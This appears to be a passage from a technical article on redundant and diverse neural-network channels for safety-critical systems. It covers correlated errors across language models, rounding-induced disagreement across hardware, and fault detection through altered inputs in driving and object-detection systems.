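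The remaining explanation for the shared errors is what the models learned in training. Developers use much of the same public text from the internet, and some also train their models on the outputs of other models. The best evidence for this explanation comes from instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon3 model with models of similar accuracy from two other developers. Before instruction tuning, κ was 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral. For the instruction-tuned versions, it was 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers used similar instruction data, which is plausible, but the comparison covers only a few models.

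None of these studies controlled what the models were trained on, so they cannot separate the effect of overlapping training text from that of training on other models' outputs. Separating the two would require training otherwise identical models with and without each source. The evidence does show that faulty answer keys and problems that are hard for people are not enough to explain the shared errors.

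Engineers can still look for models that differ without knowing the cause. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the ordinary written responses of 38 models by compressing them. Two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than separately. Models whose texts had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was fairly weak, averaging −0.22. Groups of five models chosen using this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar accuracy.

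### Asking one model several times

The simplest form of redundancy is to ask the same model again. A language model usually chooses each word or word fragment at random according to calculated probabilities, so its answers to the same question can differ. For any given question, these answers are independent draws, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies again, with θ(x) now the probability that this model answers question x wrongly.

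Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. It is wrong with probability 0.2 on 10% of them, with probability 0.9 on another 5%, and never on the rest. A single answer is then wrong 6.5% of the time, and a majority vote of three answers is wrong 5.9% of the time. Collecting more answers cannot bring the error rate below 5%, because the vote converges to the answer the model gives most often, and that answer is wrong on 5% of the questions. The error correlation between two answers is 0.66.

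Repeated answers from one model share the same θ, which can differ between models. In one test, Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining answers from three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best one. On competition mathematics, where different models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also found strong correlation between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting, though it covered only 250 items and seven models.

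Combining different models helps only if they are about equally good. Chen also tried a simple majority vote in all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was less accurate than the best model in the group, by 2 percentage points on an easier set of questions and 10 points on a harder one, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

Repeated answers can also make a wrong result look more certain than it is. In the yes-or-no example, the model gives three identical wrong answers to 73% of the questions on which it is usually wrong. A system that abstains only when the answers differ would accept all of these wrong answers.

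## The same network on different hardware: how rounding breaks exact agreement

The same trained network can give slightly different results for the same input on two processors, because computers round most of the numbers they calculate. Two channels that run copies of one network on different hardware can therefore disagree when neither has a fault. A language model's repeated answers usually differ because the program picks words at random, but rounding can make them differ even when that random choice is switched off.

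### Three numbers, two sums

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with a toy computer that keeps only one digit. To work out 7 + 4 − 5 from left to right, it adds 7 and 4, rounds 11 to 10, subtracts 5 and gets 5. If it starts with 4 − 5 and then adds 7, nothing needs rounding and it gets 6, the right answer.

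Real formats keep more digits, but the same thing happens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, because 1.0016 is closer to 1 than to 1.0078, and then adding 0.0027 also gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 is just over halfway to 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

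In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these three numbers, though other sums differ in the last digit. The typical difference depends on how many bits the format uses for the fraction.

| Format | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 10 | 0.00098 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 7 | 0.0078 |
| 8-bit floating point (E4M3) | 3 | 0.125 |

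### What changes the order

A network adds hundreds or thousands of products for each number it passes to the next layer. A processor can add them one after another, or keep eight running totals and combine them at the end. Modern processors keep several totals by using vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A processor with wider vectors keeps more running totals, so it adds the products in a different order.

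Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image classifiers on 75 platforms, each a combination of processor, core count and memory. The same network with the same input produced up to 26 different sets of output scores. On two-core machines, the Intel processors' outputs differed according to the vector instructions each generation supports. With 16 cores, each core's share of the work was too small to fill the wider vectors, and the number of different outputs fell from five to three.

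Graphics processors (GPUs) add another cause of disagreement because they can calculate a layer of image filters in several ways. Some of these transform the numbers first, which changes what gets rounded as well as the order of operations. The software library in the experiment timed each method once, just before the first image, and used the fastest. Other activity on the computer affects the timing, so the library may use a different method on the same GPU after a restart. In 33 sessions on one GPU, Schlögl and colleagues recorded six different sequences of methods and four different outputs.

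Driver and library updates can also change low-level arithmetic (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). Updating the software on only one channel may therefore break exact agreement, even if the network is unchanged.

Language models usually run on servers that process requests from several users together, in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs divide their sums according to the size of the batch, so the order of addition depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason language-model services give varying answers. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials with varying batches produced as many as 18 different outputs in one test.

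Coarser arithmetic can reduce the number of different outputs that processors produce from the same network. When Schlögl and colleagues converted one network to different formats, a group of processors gave nine different outputs in 32-bit arithmetic but three in 16-bit. Rounding to 16 bits turns many slightly different numbers into the same one, but any difference that remains is larger.

### From a last digit to a different decision

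A rounding difference in the first layer spreads to many numbers in the next, usually in weakened form, because positive and negative differences partly cancel. Functions that replace negative sums with zero also erase any difference between two negative sums. Schlögl and colleagues followed the differences through a classifier's 60 layers and found that they grew and shrank, and that two versions of the calculation could become identical again. Because the weights are frozen, the differences do not change them as they do during training.

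The rounding difference left in the output matters only if the decision is close. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, an Intel processor classified an image as a shirt with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave 0.98742346. On another input, the Intel processor reported a shirt with confidence 0.50000011, and the AMD processor reported a coat with confidence 0.49999996. The label rarely changes like this on ordinary images.

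Object detectors have a similar weak point. YOLO by default accepts only objects with a confidence above 0.5, as Caro, Tabani and colleagues (2023), in *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection*, explain. Take a simplified detector that converts a raw score s into a confidence with the formula

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

so that a confidence above 0.5 requires s above 0. For a barely visible pedestrian, the last layer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, then subtracts 1, all in BF16. Channel A adds the two small numbers first and gets s = 0.0078, a confidence of 0.502, so it reports a pedestrian. Channel B starts from 1 and gets s = 0, a confidence of exactly 0.500, so it reports nothing. Exact arithmetic would give 0.501. For a clearly visible pedestrian, the same difference in s might change the confidence from 0.900 to 0.901, and both channels would report the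 person.

The number of mismatches depends on how many scores fall near the threshold. Suppose the detector scores ten possible objects in each of 25 frames a second, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the two channels' scores for each object differ by 0.002, the threshold falls between them about once every two seconds. If they differ by a ten-millionth, as they might in 32-bit arithmetic, this happens about once in 11 hours. Real scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which would make mismatches rarer. But a comparator that checks the scores bit for bit would report a mismatch almost constantly in either case.

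Attackers can deliberately search for inputs on which a network's decision is close. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes images altered so that a network classifies them one way with Intel's mathematics library and another way with Nvidia's. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for slightly altered medical images that a model classified correctly on one GPU but wrongly on several. They succeeded for 21% to 98% of images, depending on the model and software. Ordinary images would cause far fewer mismatches, because these rates come from a deliberate search.

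Verification programs can prove that no small change to an input alters a network's decision, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of these proofs. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for either channel.

### Why language models diverge so often

An image classifier makes one decision per image, while a language model makes one for every token, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. If rounding flips a single near-tie between tokens, all the text that follows can change.

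Yuan and colleagues tested this with models set to always pick the most probable token. They used twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model gave diverging answers to more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but to only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. At one point where two answers split, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another.

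The 90% figure includes every problem on which any of the twelve answers diverged, so two channels would disagree less often. Wang and colleagues compared two set-ups of a medical language model, one without distributed computation and one spread over two GPUs. The outputs differed on 25.5% of one large group of questions and 45.8% of another. The questions were unaltered, but the percentages include any change in output, and some changes may not have affected the medical advice.

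Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, changed even less, replacing one program for multiplying 8-bit numbers with another that does the same job on the same GPU. All 64 texts in the largest comparison came out differently, although in a smaller test each program had reproduced its own texts exactly after a restart. When Chen gave both versions the same preceding text at every step, their tokens differed at only 4.7% of positions, mostly where the top two candidates were close. That rate is enough to explain why no whole text matched. If each token had an independent 4.7% chance of differing, the probability that a 256-token text would match throughout would be 0.953²⁵⁶, or about four in a million.

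### The consistent comparison problem

Redundant software had this problem long before it used neural networks. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nobody can guarantee that separately written programs will reach consistent results when they compare numbers of limited precision. If a threshold is 0.5, two correct programs may calculate 0.4999 and 0.5001 for the same quantity and then carry out entirely different steps. A voter may then receive conflicting outputs even though neither program has a fault.

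Adding a tolerance to the threshold only moves the point at which channels can disagree. If each program accepts anything above 0.49 instead of 0.5, channels that compute 0.4899 and 0.4901 will give different answers. Rounding to two decimal places before comparing with 0.5 moves the point to 0.495. Any rule that a channel applies to its own number must switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere, and rounding errors can put two channels on opposite sides of that point. The comparison function that Knight and Leveson gave their students in 1986 had a tolerance, so it had such points too.

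A neural network may compare millions of sums with zero for every image, but most of these comparisons are harmless, even when two channels take different branches. Negative sums usually become zero, so a sum of 0.0001 in one channel and −0.0001 in the other become 0.0001 and 0, which are nearly the same. A small difference can still cause a jump when the system picks the highest score, applies a confidence threshold, discards one of two overlapping boxes or chooses the next token.

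A detector can avoid much of this problem if its channels pass their scores to the comparator before either makes a decision. In the pedestrian example, the comparator receives 0.502 and 0.500, and the system can average them and apply the threshold once. This also needs a tolerance, but on the difference between the channels' scores. If rounding never moves healthy scores more than 0.005 apart, a limit of 0.01 causes no false alarms, whatever the scores are. The engineer has to establish that bound, and a failure in the single decision step could defeat both channels.

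Channels that run language models would have to exchange scores at every token. If each channel writes its whole answer first, rounding can make them choose different tokens at an early near-tie. The two texts may then have little in common, and no tolerance on the scores can make them agree.

### The cost of restoring agreement

Engineers can also remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of addition. LMSYS did this for language models with batch-invariant programs, which divide their sums the same way whatever the batch size. In the same tests that had produced up to 18 different outputs, every prompt now gave only one. The average slowdown was about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. LMSYS recommends the slower mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments.

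A camera-based detector in a car may avoid this drawback, because its designer can fix the image size, batch size and calculation method in advance. But fixing the order of operations on one type of chip does not make its results match those of another type. Schlögl and colleagues point out that different GPUs support different calculation methods, so their results can differ even in a library's deterministic mode. Exact agreement is therefore easiest between channels with identical hardware and software, but those channels also share any design faults.

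More precise arithmetic makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. According to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit calculation takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit calculation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Wang and colleagues raised the precision of only the most sensitive layers, after which their search for mismatches succeeded 21% of the time on average, down from 56%.

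Whole numbers avoid the problem in the sums themselves, because adding them involves no rounding as long as the total fits. In the networks that Chen tested, every weight and input is an 8-bit whole number, and no product exceeds 16,256. A 32-bit total can hold at least 132,104 such products, and the longest sum had 12,288, so every order of addition gives exactly the same total.

Yet Chen's two programs still produced different texts. After adding up the whole numbers, each program multiplies the total by scale factors to return it to its normal range and rounds the result to BF16. The two programs do this slightly differently, so given identical inputs, they differed on about five numbers in a million, never by more than one BF16 step. Chen then rounded the scale factors for the weights to powers of two, because multiplying by a power of two normally needs no rounding. All the texts compared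 then matched, 8 out of 8 for the smaller model and 16 out of 16 for the larger.

That result is convincing evidence of the cause, but Chen did not measure how rounding the scale factors affects accuracy. A different serving program still gave different results on seven of eight texts, because the rest of the network still used floating-point arithmetic. To get exact agreement from integers, a designer would have to use them throughout the network. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, the sums themselves depend on the order of addition, and the share of differing results rose from 8% for sums of 512 products to 53% for sums of 32,768.

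### How little diversity rounding provides

Rounding differences can make copies of a network fail on different inputs only when the decision is close. If a network gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.02 and the detection threshold is 0.5, a change in the third decimal place will not affect the outcome, and both copies will miss the person.

Caro and colleagues ran the same YOLO detector in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On labelled images containing people or vehicles, the 32-bit version missed 4,135 of 9,404 objects and the 16-bit version missed 4,178. On unlabelled driving videos, 51,297 detections matched, 1,472 came only from the 32-bit version and 857 came only from the 16-bit version. The two versions therefore disagreed on 4.3% of detections, counting each match once.

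These totals allow only a rough estimate of how many objects both versions missed. If the versions disagreed equally often on the labelled images, about 280 detections would differ there. Even if all 280 were real objects, both versions would have missed about 4,016 of the same objects, or about 97% of each version's misses. If they disagreed twice as often, they would still share 93%. A system that accepted an object when either version reported it would therefore miss only slightly fewer objects than one version alone. Even retraining with a new random seed changes far more of a network's answers, though it leaves many errors shared.

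### A cheaper accelerator as a checker

A reduced-precision copy can still detect hardware faults. Caro Roca and colleagues propose pairing the main accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic, with a cheaper one that drops some bits of each number. The second accelerator keeps up with the first and uses the same stream of data from memory, so the design avoids the cost of full duplication.

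The two accelerators' outputs can't be compared exactly, because they differ even when both accelerators are working correctly. The design therefore gives up the simple bit-for-bit check of lockstep processors in return for lower cost.

Many of the errors that the coarser accelerator misses may not matter. In an automotive study, Caro and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of 16-bit calculations that already used simplified arithmetic. With one flip in every 10,000 results, or about a million per frame, the detector found 5,227 labelled objects, compared with 5,230 with no flips. With one flip in every 1,000, false detections rose from 1,023 to 1,219. But the researchers flipped only fraction bits. A flip in the exponent, which sets a number's scale, can change the number enormously, and a coarse checker should catch many errors of that size.

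Caro Roca and colleagues report that, with a simple rule for comparing the accelerators, faults led to missed or false detections of only a few relatively small objects. An error in the shared data stream still reaches both accelerators, so the memory needs its own protection. The missed objects, though small in the image, may also be people or vehicles far ahead. A transient fault lasts only a moment, so the detector may find them in the next frame. But a permanent fault could hide the same object in frame after frame, so the system also needs hardware tests that do not depend on comparing detections.

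## Two copies of one model given slightly different inputs: telling a fault from normal variation

Two copies of a network can run one after the other on one processor, which saves the cost of a second chip. A transient fault normally corrupts only one copy, but a permanent defect corrupts both. If the copies receive the same input, the defect causes the same error in each, and a comparator detects no difference. Giving each copy a slightly different input can expose the defect, but then the copies' results also differ when the hardware has no fault.

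Ordinary software has an exact version of this technique. Rapita Systems' *Is it possible to use diversity on a single processor* describes a tool that runs a calculation a second time with the data multiplied by −2, divides the new result by −2 and compares it with the first. Suppose a processor has to add 3 and 5, and a defect forces the last binary digit of every sum to 1. The first run gives 9 instead of 8, and repeating it would give 9 again. The altered run adds −6 and −10, the defect turns −16 into −15, and whole-number division by −2 gives 7, which differs from 9 and so reveals the defect.

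*Using metamorphic relations in redundancy-based fault/intrusion tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Lonetti and Bertolino, 2025) proposes building redundant systems around rules of this kind, called metamorphic relations, which must hold between different inputs and their outputs. For a neural network, these relations usually hold only approximately. If one camera image is a mirror image of another, a good detector should report mirrored boxes, but they may be a few pixels off and have slightly different confidences. The comparator therefore needs a tolerance, and someone has to work out how large it should be.

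### Alternate frames for two driving agents

*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) proposes DiverseAV, which runs two copies of a driving program, called agents, on the same hardware. One agent receives the even-numbered camera frames and the other the odd-numbered ones. The car follows the command of whichever agent processed the latest frame.

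Each agent does half the work, so the pair needs little more computing time than a single agent. In the tests, average GPU use rose from 14% to 15%, although memory use doubled. But each agent drives on older information. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which cars could drive safely on 10 frames a second instead of 30 in many situations. In their own fault-free tests, the car stayed within 50 centimetres of the path it took with one agent.

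Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene but have different pixel values. If a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in each of its three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change. In KITTI, a collection of recordings from real drives, a typical pixel changed by 8 bits from one frame to the next, while a typical object moved only 5 pixels across an image about 1,240 pixels wide. A defective circuit is therefore likely to corrupt the two copies' calculations differently when they process different frames.

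The agent in the experiment used a neural network to turn images from three cameras into a short path, and an ordinary control program to turn the path into throttle, brake and steering commands. DiverseAV compares only the commands, so engineers can add it without knowing how the agent works, and errors that never reach the commands do not trigger an alarm.

Comparing agents can also reveal errors that are hard to spot in one agent's output. In one simulated drive with a permanent GPU fault, the control program smoothed out the effect so well that a single agent's throttle commands looked normal, but with two agents the commands visibly diverged.

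### Learning how much divergence is normal

Jha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by running both agents on fault-free hardware and recording the largest difference between their commands. The acceptable difference depends on what the car is doing, so they divided the car's possible states into small ranges and stored a separate limit for each. The throttle and brake limits depend on speed and acceleration, and the steering limit depends on how fast the car is turning and how quickly that rate is changing.

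Suppose the two throttle commands never differed by more than 0.08 while the car cruised at 50 km/h, but differed by up to 0.25 while it accelerated hard. A difference of 0.15 would then raise an alarm during cruising but not during hard acceleration.

The agents diverge most when the plan changes between two frames. If it changes from slowing down to speeding up, for example, one agent may brake for an instant while the other accelerates. DiverseAV therefore averages the differences over several recent frames. Averaging over more frames removes more of these brief jumps but can delay the alarm.

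The training drives were three simulated routes of 10 to 15 minutes each, through ordinary city and highway traffic. They contained no accidents or emergency braking, which Jha and colleagues kept for the tests. This is a fair check of whether the limits work in new situations, but each limit is only the largest difference recorded in training, and normal variation can exceed it. If a car has been in a certain state n times under comparable conditions, the next difference has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest so far. A limit based on 50 observations will therefore be exceeded by about one new observation in 51. States that the car rarely enters during training, such as very hard braking, get the least reliable limits.

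### What the injected faults showed

The tests used three dangerous situations in a driving simulator: the car ahead brakes hard, a car cuts in from the next lane, and two cars collide in front of the agent's car. Jha and colleagues injected one fault per run. They imitated a transient fault by corrupting the result of a single instruction, and a permanent fault by corrupting every result of one type of instruction, such as every addition of a certain kind. They left out faults in main memory, which they assumed had its own error correction.

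Faults in the main processor caused many software crashes and freezes, which the system detects anyway, but no accidents. Faults in the GPU, which does most of the network's arithmetic, were more dangerous. Of 3,039 runs with a GPU fault, 372 ended in a software crash or freeze. Another 37 led to a hazard, either a collision (19 runs) or a deviation of more than 2 metres from the normal path (18 runs).

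For GPU faults, DiverseAV had a precision of 0.87 (the share of alarms that concerned a real hazard) and a recall of 0.87 (the share of hazards that raised an alarm). Jha and colleagues also tested a fully duplicated system, in which each agent had its own processor and received every frame, and a single agent whose commands they compared with its previous ones. The table's last column follows from the precision.

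| System | Precision | Recall | False alarms for each hazard detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Full duplication | 0.18 | 0.84 | 4.6 |
| Single agent | 0.17 | 0.52 | 4.9 |

Full duplication did worse than one might expect because its agents normally agree closely, so the limits on how far they may differ are tight and many harmless faults exceed them. Comparing every instruction would detect all the faults, but it would take a lot of computation and cause even more unnecessary alarms. DiverseAV has looser limits and ignores most harmless faults. Its figures slightly overstate its performance because they come from the best of several settings tried on the test situations.

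When DiverseAV did detect a hazard, the alarm usually came well over a second before the collision. That is longer than the 0.82 seconds human drivers take to start braking, so a backup system would have some time to act.

Jha and colleagues estimate the probability of a missed hazard at 0.001, because DiverseAV missed four hazards in 3,189 runs. That total appears to include 150 runs without any fault. Most faults are harmless even if the detector misses them, so it is more useful to divide the four misses by the 37 hazardous runs, which gives a miss rate of 11%. The recall of 0.87 likewise means that about one hazard in eight went undetected.

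A permanent fault can escape detection if it changes both agents' commands by similar amounts. Suppose the correct throttle commands are 0.30 and 0.31, and a defect makes every result 20% too large. The agents command 0.36 and 0.372. The difference grows only from 0.01 to 0.012, so no alarm follows and the car accelerates too hard. A second processor without the defect would produce 0.31 and expose the error. DiverseAV avoids the cost of a second processor but loses some of this protection.

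DiverseAV raised no alarms in the 150 fault-free runs, but these lasted only 30 to 60 seconds each, or between 1.25 and 2.5 hours in total. If no event occurs in T hours, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/T an hour, so there could still be one or two false alarms an hour. The precision of 0.87 does not show that most alarms on the road would be real, because nearly all the test runs contained a fault. Real faults are so rare on the road that even a few false alarms on healthy hardware would greatly outnumber them.

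### Altered images for an object detector

Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center apply a similar idea to object detection, but give each copy a different version of the same frame. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes changing the image in ways that affect the calculations but should not affect what the detector finds, such as adding a little random noise. The method needs no special hardware, but every copy processes every frame, so running two or three copies at full speed takes two or three times as much computing power. DiverseAV's agents instead divide the frames between them.

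Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) uses two or three copies of the object detector YOLOv4 and offers 17 ways to alter the input image. Some move the image by flipping it, tilting it slightly or shifting it by 5 pixels. Others change the pixel values by blurring, sharpening, adding noise, adjusting the brightness or blanking out 5% of the image. In the three-copy example, one copy receives the original image, another a mirror image and the third an image shifted to the right.

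An alteration is useful only if the detector still works well on the altered image. A horizontal flip should do little harm, because a mirrored street still looks plausible. A vertical flip turns the cars upside down, and few detectors have been trained on such images. Blurring over 5 pixels may hardly affect a nearby lorry but could erase a pedestrian only 8 pixels wide. A flip can also change an object's meaning. A mirrored left-turn sign looks like a right-turn sign, so the software would have to swap the two labels before comparing results.

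The alteration should also make a hardware fault affect the copies differently. Suppose a defect always wipes out the calculations for the left edge of the image. If both copies receive the image in the same orientation, with a little noise added to one, both will miss a pedestrian on the left. If one copy receives a mirror image, it will instead miss objects on the right of the real scene, and the two results will not match. Mirroring or shifting the image should therefore protect better against this kind of defect than adding noise or changing the brightness.

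The Barcelona tool can test for this directly by corrupting a random operation in a random layer of the network, either in one copy or in the same place in every copy. The first option imitates an isolated fault, and the second imitates a fault with a common cause, such as a voltage drop or a defect in a shared circuit. Comparing the results would show how much of the protection comes from the altered images and how much from having a healthy copy.

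The group has continued to develop the method. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, a European Commission page, lists a 2025 journal article on it. In the same year, SAFEXPLAIN (2025), the research project behind this work, released software with a library that alters an image in several ways and runs the network on each version. The results should be "semantically-identical, yet not bit-identical".

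### Matching two lists of boxes

A detector returns a list of objects, each with a label, a confidence and a box around its position. To compare two lists, the system first has to decide which boxes refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch.

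Suppose copy A receives an image 640 pixels wide and copy B receives its mirror image. Copy B finds a pedestrian between 395 and 435 pixels from the left. The software undoes the flip by subtracting these positions from 640, which puts the pedestrian between 205 and 245. Copy A's box runs from 200 to 240, and both boxes run from 100 to 200 pixels from the top. The boxes overlap by 35 × 100 = 3,500 square pixels. Each box covers 4,000, so together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,500 = 4,500, and the IoU is 3,500/4,500, or 0.78.

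The table shows the full lists. Each box appears as its left and right edges, then its top and bottom edges.

| Object | Copy A | Copy B, after undoing the flip | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 300–400, 200–260, confidence 0.95 | 304–404, 202–262, confidence 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Near pedestrian | 200–240, 100–200, confidence 0.88 | 205–245, 100–200, confidence 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Distant pedestrian | 520–532, 150–180, confidence 0.55 | No box | – |

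The comparator starts with the pair of boxes that overlap most, matches them if they have the same label and an IoU of at least 0.5, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It matches the two boxes for the car and the two for the near pedestrian, but leaves the distant pedestrian unmatched.

The comparison should also tolerate some differences in labels. The Barcelona tool combines cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into a single class, "vehicle", so the results still match if one copy reports a truck and the other a bus in the same place. This is reasonable if the car should avoid both.

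A fixed IoU limit is stricter for small objects. If copy B had also found the distant pedestrian, but 5 pixels further to the right, the two boxes would have had an IoU of only 0.41, and the comparator would have treated one person as two, each reported by only one copy. Lowering the limit to 0.3 would fix this, but the comparator could then match two different people. For example, two people's boxes that are each 40 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 20 pixels have an IoU of 0.33.

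### What to do about an object that only one copy found

The system now has to decide whether to act on the distant pedestrian and whether to suspect a hardware fault, and it needs different rules for the two decisions.

The Barcelona tool offers three ways to merge the results for the first decision. Suppose copy B gave the pedestrian a confidence of 0.47, just below the tool's default threshold of 0.5. Taking the maximum gives copy A's 0.55, so the system reports the pedestrian. Averaging gives 0.51, with the same result. A vote ends in a tie, which a third copy would have to break. Taking the maximum is the safest choice if missing a person is much worse than braking unnecessarily, but it keeps every false object that any copy reports with a confidence above the threshold.

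For the second decision, the confidences are more informative than the missing box. A difference of 0.08 in confidence is probably normal variation between an image and its mirror image. A confidence of 0.55 in one copy and 0.01 in the other would be more suspicious, though a difficult image can cause that too.

Many dangerous hardware faults have much larger effects than normal variation. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), by researchers at Intel Labs and the Technical University of Munich, found that a single flipped bit can add more than 100 false objects to an image or remove about 90% of the real ones. *Characterizing DNN Failures Between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults* (2022) reports that transient faults often caused an important object to be misclassified as a harmless one, such as a man as a mushroom. If copy A lists three objects and copy B lists 103, comparing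 the lists will reveal the fault even with a generous tolerance. But a fault that removes only the distant pedestrian produces the same two lists as normal variation.

### Setting the alarm

At 30 frames a second, the system makes 108,000 comparisons an hour. If one comparison in 10,000 gives a false alarm, that is about 11 an hour. Even one in a million means a false alarm roughly every nine hours, which is too often if each one makes the car pull over.

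A simple model shows how reducing false alarms makes the system miss more faults. Suppose that on healthy hardware, the difference between the copies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that a certain fault shifts this difference by 5σ. The table shows the effect of raising the alarm threshold.

| Alarm limit | False alarms | Chance of missing the fault in one frame |
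|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 292 an hour | 2.3% |
| 4σ | 6.8 an hour | 16% |
| 5σ | One in 16 hours | 50% |
| 6σ | One in 4,700 hours | 84% |

Suppose real faults of this size occur once in 10,000 hours. A limit of 5σ would then produce about 620 false alarms for each real fault. A limit of 6σ would produce about two, but the system would usually miss the fault in any one frame. Real differences probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, because they jump when a plan changes or a confidence crosses a threshold, so these false-alarm figures are likely too low.

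Waiting for several large differences in a row can reduce false alarms. With a limit of 3σ, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.0027³ if frames are independent, or about one every 470 hours. A lasting fault would exceed the limit in all three frames 93% of the time. But video frames are not independent, since a pedestrian who is hard to recognise in one frame is usually hard to recognise in the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, three in a row would occur about 73 times an hour. Waiting also means missing a fault that affects only one frame, which is acceptable if one bad frame cannot cause an accident.

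A designer can make faults easier to tell from normal variation by choosing input alterations that make healthy copies differ less. If σ halves and the fault still shifts the difference by the same amount, the shift doubles to 10σ. A limit of 6σ then gives very few false alarms and almost never misses the fault. But copies with nearly identical inputs are also more likely to respond in the same way to a permanent defect in a shared processor, so the best alteration changes the arithmetic substantially while barely affecting the detections.

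Other methods don't need a second copy. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a small supervising network to recognise when a bit error in an image classifier's weights had caused a wrong answer. The supervising network relies on how the classifier normally relates classes, and it detected single errors with over 90% accuracy. This takes much less computation than running the classifier twice. But a vehicle would still need a very low rate of false alarms, because wrongly flagging 1% of healthy frames would produce 1,080 alarms an hour.

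### Whether altered inputs also prevent mispredictions

Jha and colleagues explicitly excluded mispredictions from the faults that DiverseAV should detect. If the network misses a stopped lorry in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, a fortieth of a second later in their simulator. Both agents then keep accelerating, and their commands agree.

Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain DIVRED*, the page for its openly licensed tool, presents the method as protection against both random hardware faults and "AI model inaccuracies". The method can protect against model inaccuracies only when they depend on small details of the image. All the copies have the same weights, so none of them can recognise something the network never learned to recognise.

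Eckhardt and Lee's model can be used to estimate the benefit. Let θ(x) now be the share of alterations under which the network gets object x wrong. Suppose it recognises 94% of pedestrians under every alteration, misses 4% under every alteration, and misses the other 2% under half of them. One copy then misses 4% + 1% = 5% of pedestrians on average. Two copies with independently chosen alterations both miss the same 4% + 0.5% = 4.5% on average, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.89.

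If the system accepts a pedestrian reported by either copy, misses fall from 5% to 4.5%, and a third copy lowers them to 4.25%. A majority vote among three copies still misses 5% because, like a single copy, it is right on only half of the borderline cases. Adding more copies cannot bring misses below 4% under any of these rules.

The real proportions depend on the detector and the alterations, but tests with larger changes to the input provide some evidence. In Nagao and Machida's driving simulator, adding a second camera beside the first reduced errors by only about a fifth, even with an ideal voter, while adding a second detector of a different design roughly halved them. Shifting an image by 5 pixels provides no new view of the scene, so it will probably help less than a second camera.

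Altering the image can also make the system less accurate. If blurring raises a copy's error rate from 5% to 10%, two copies given blurred images can both miss a distant pedestrian and outvote the copy that detected the pedestrian in the original image. A designer should therefore compare the complete system with a single network given the unaltered image, and count both false detections and missed objects.

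Disagreement between the copies is still a useful warning. In the example, they disagree on half of the borderline pedestrians, and the system could slow down when they do. But it gets no warning about the 4% that every copy misses. To address mispredictions, the same group has also tried combining several different models, as in the work by Aldomà and colleagues. This at least allows one model to recognise what another has not learned.

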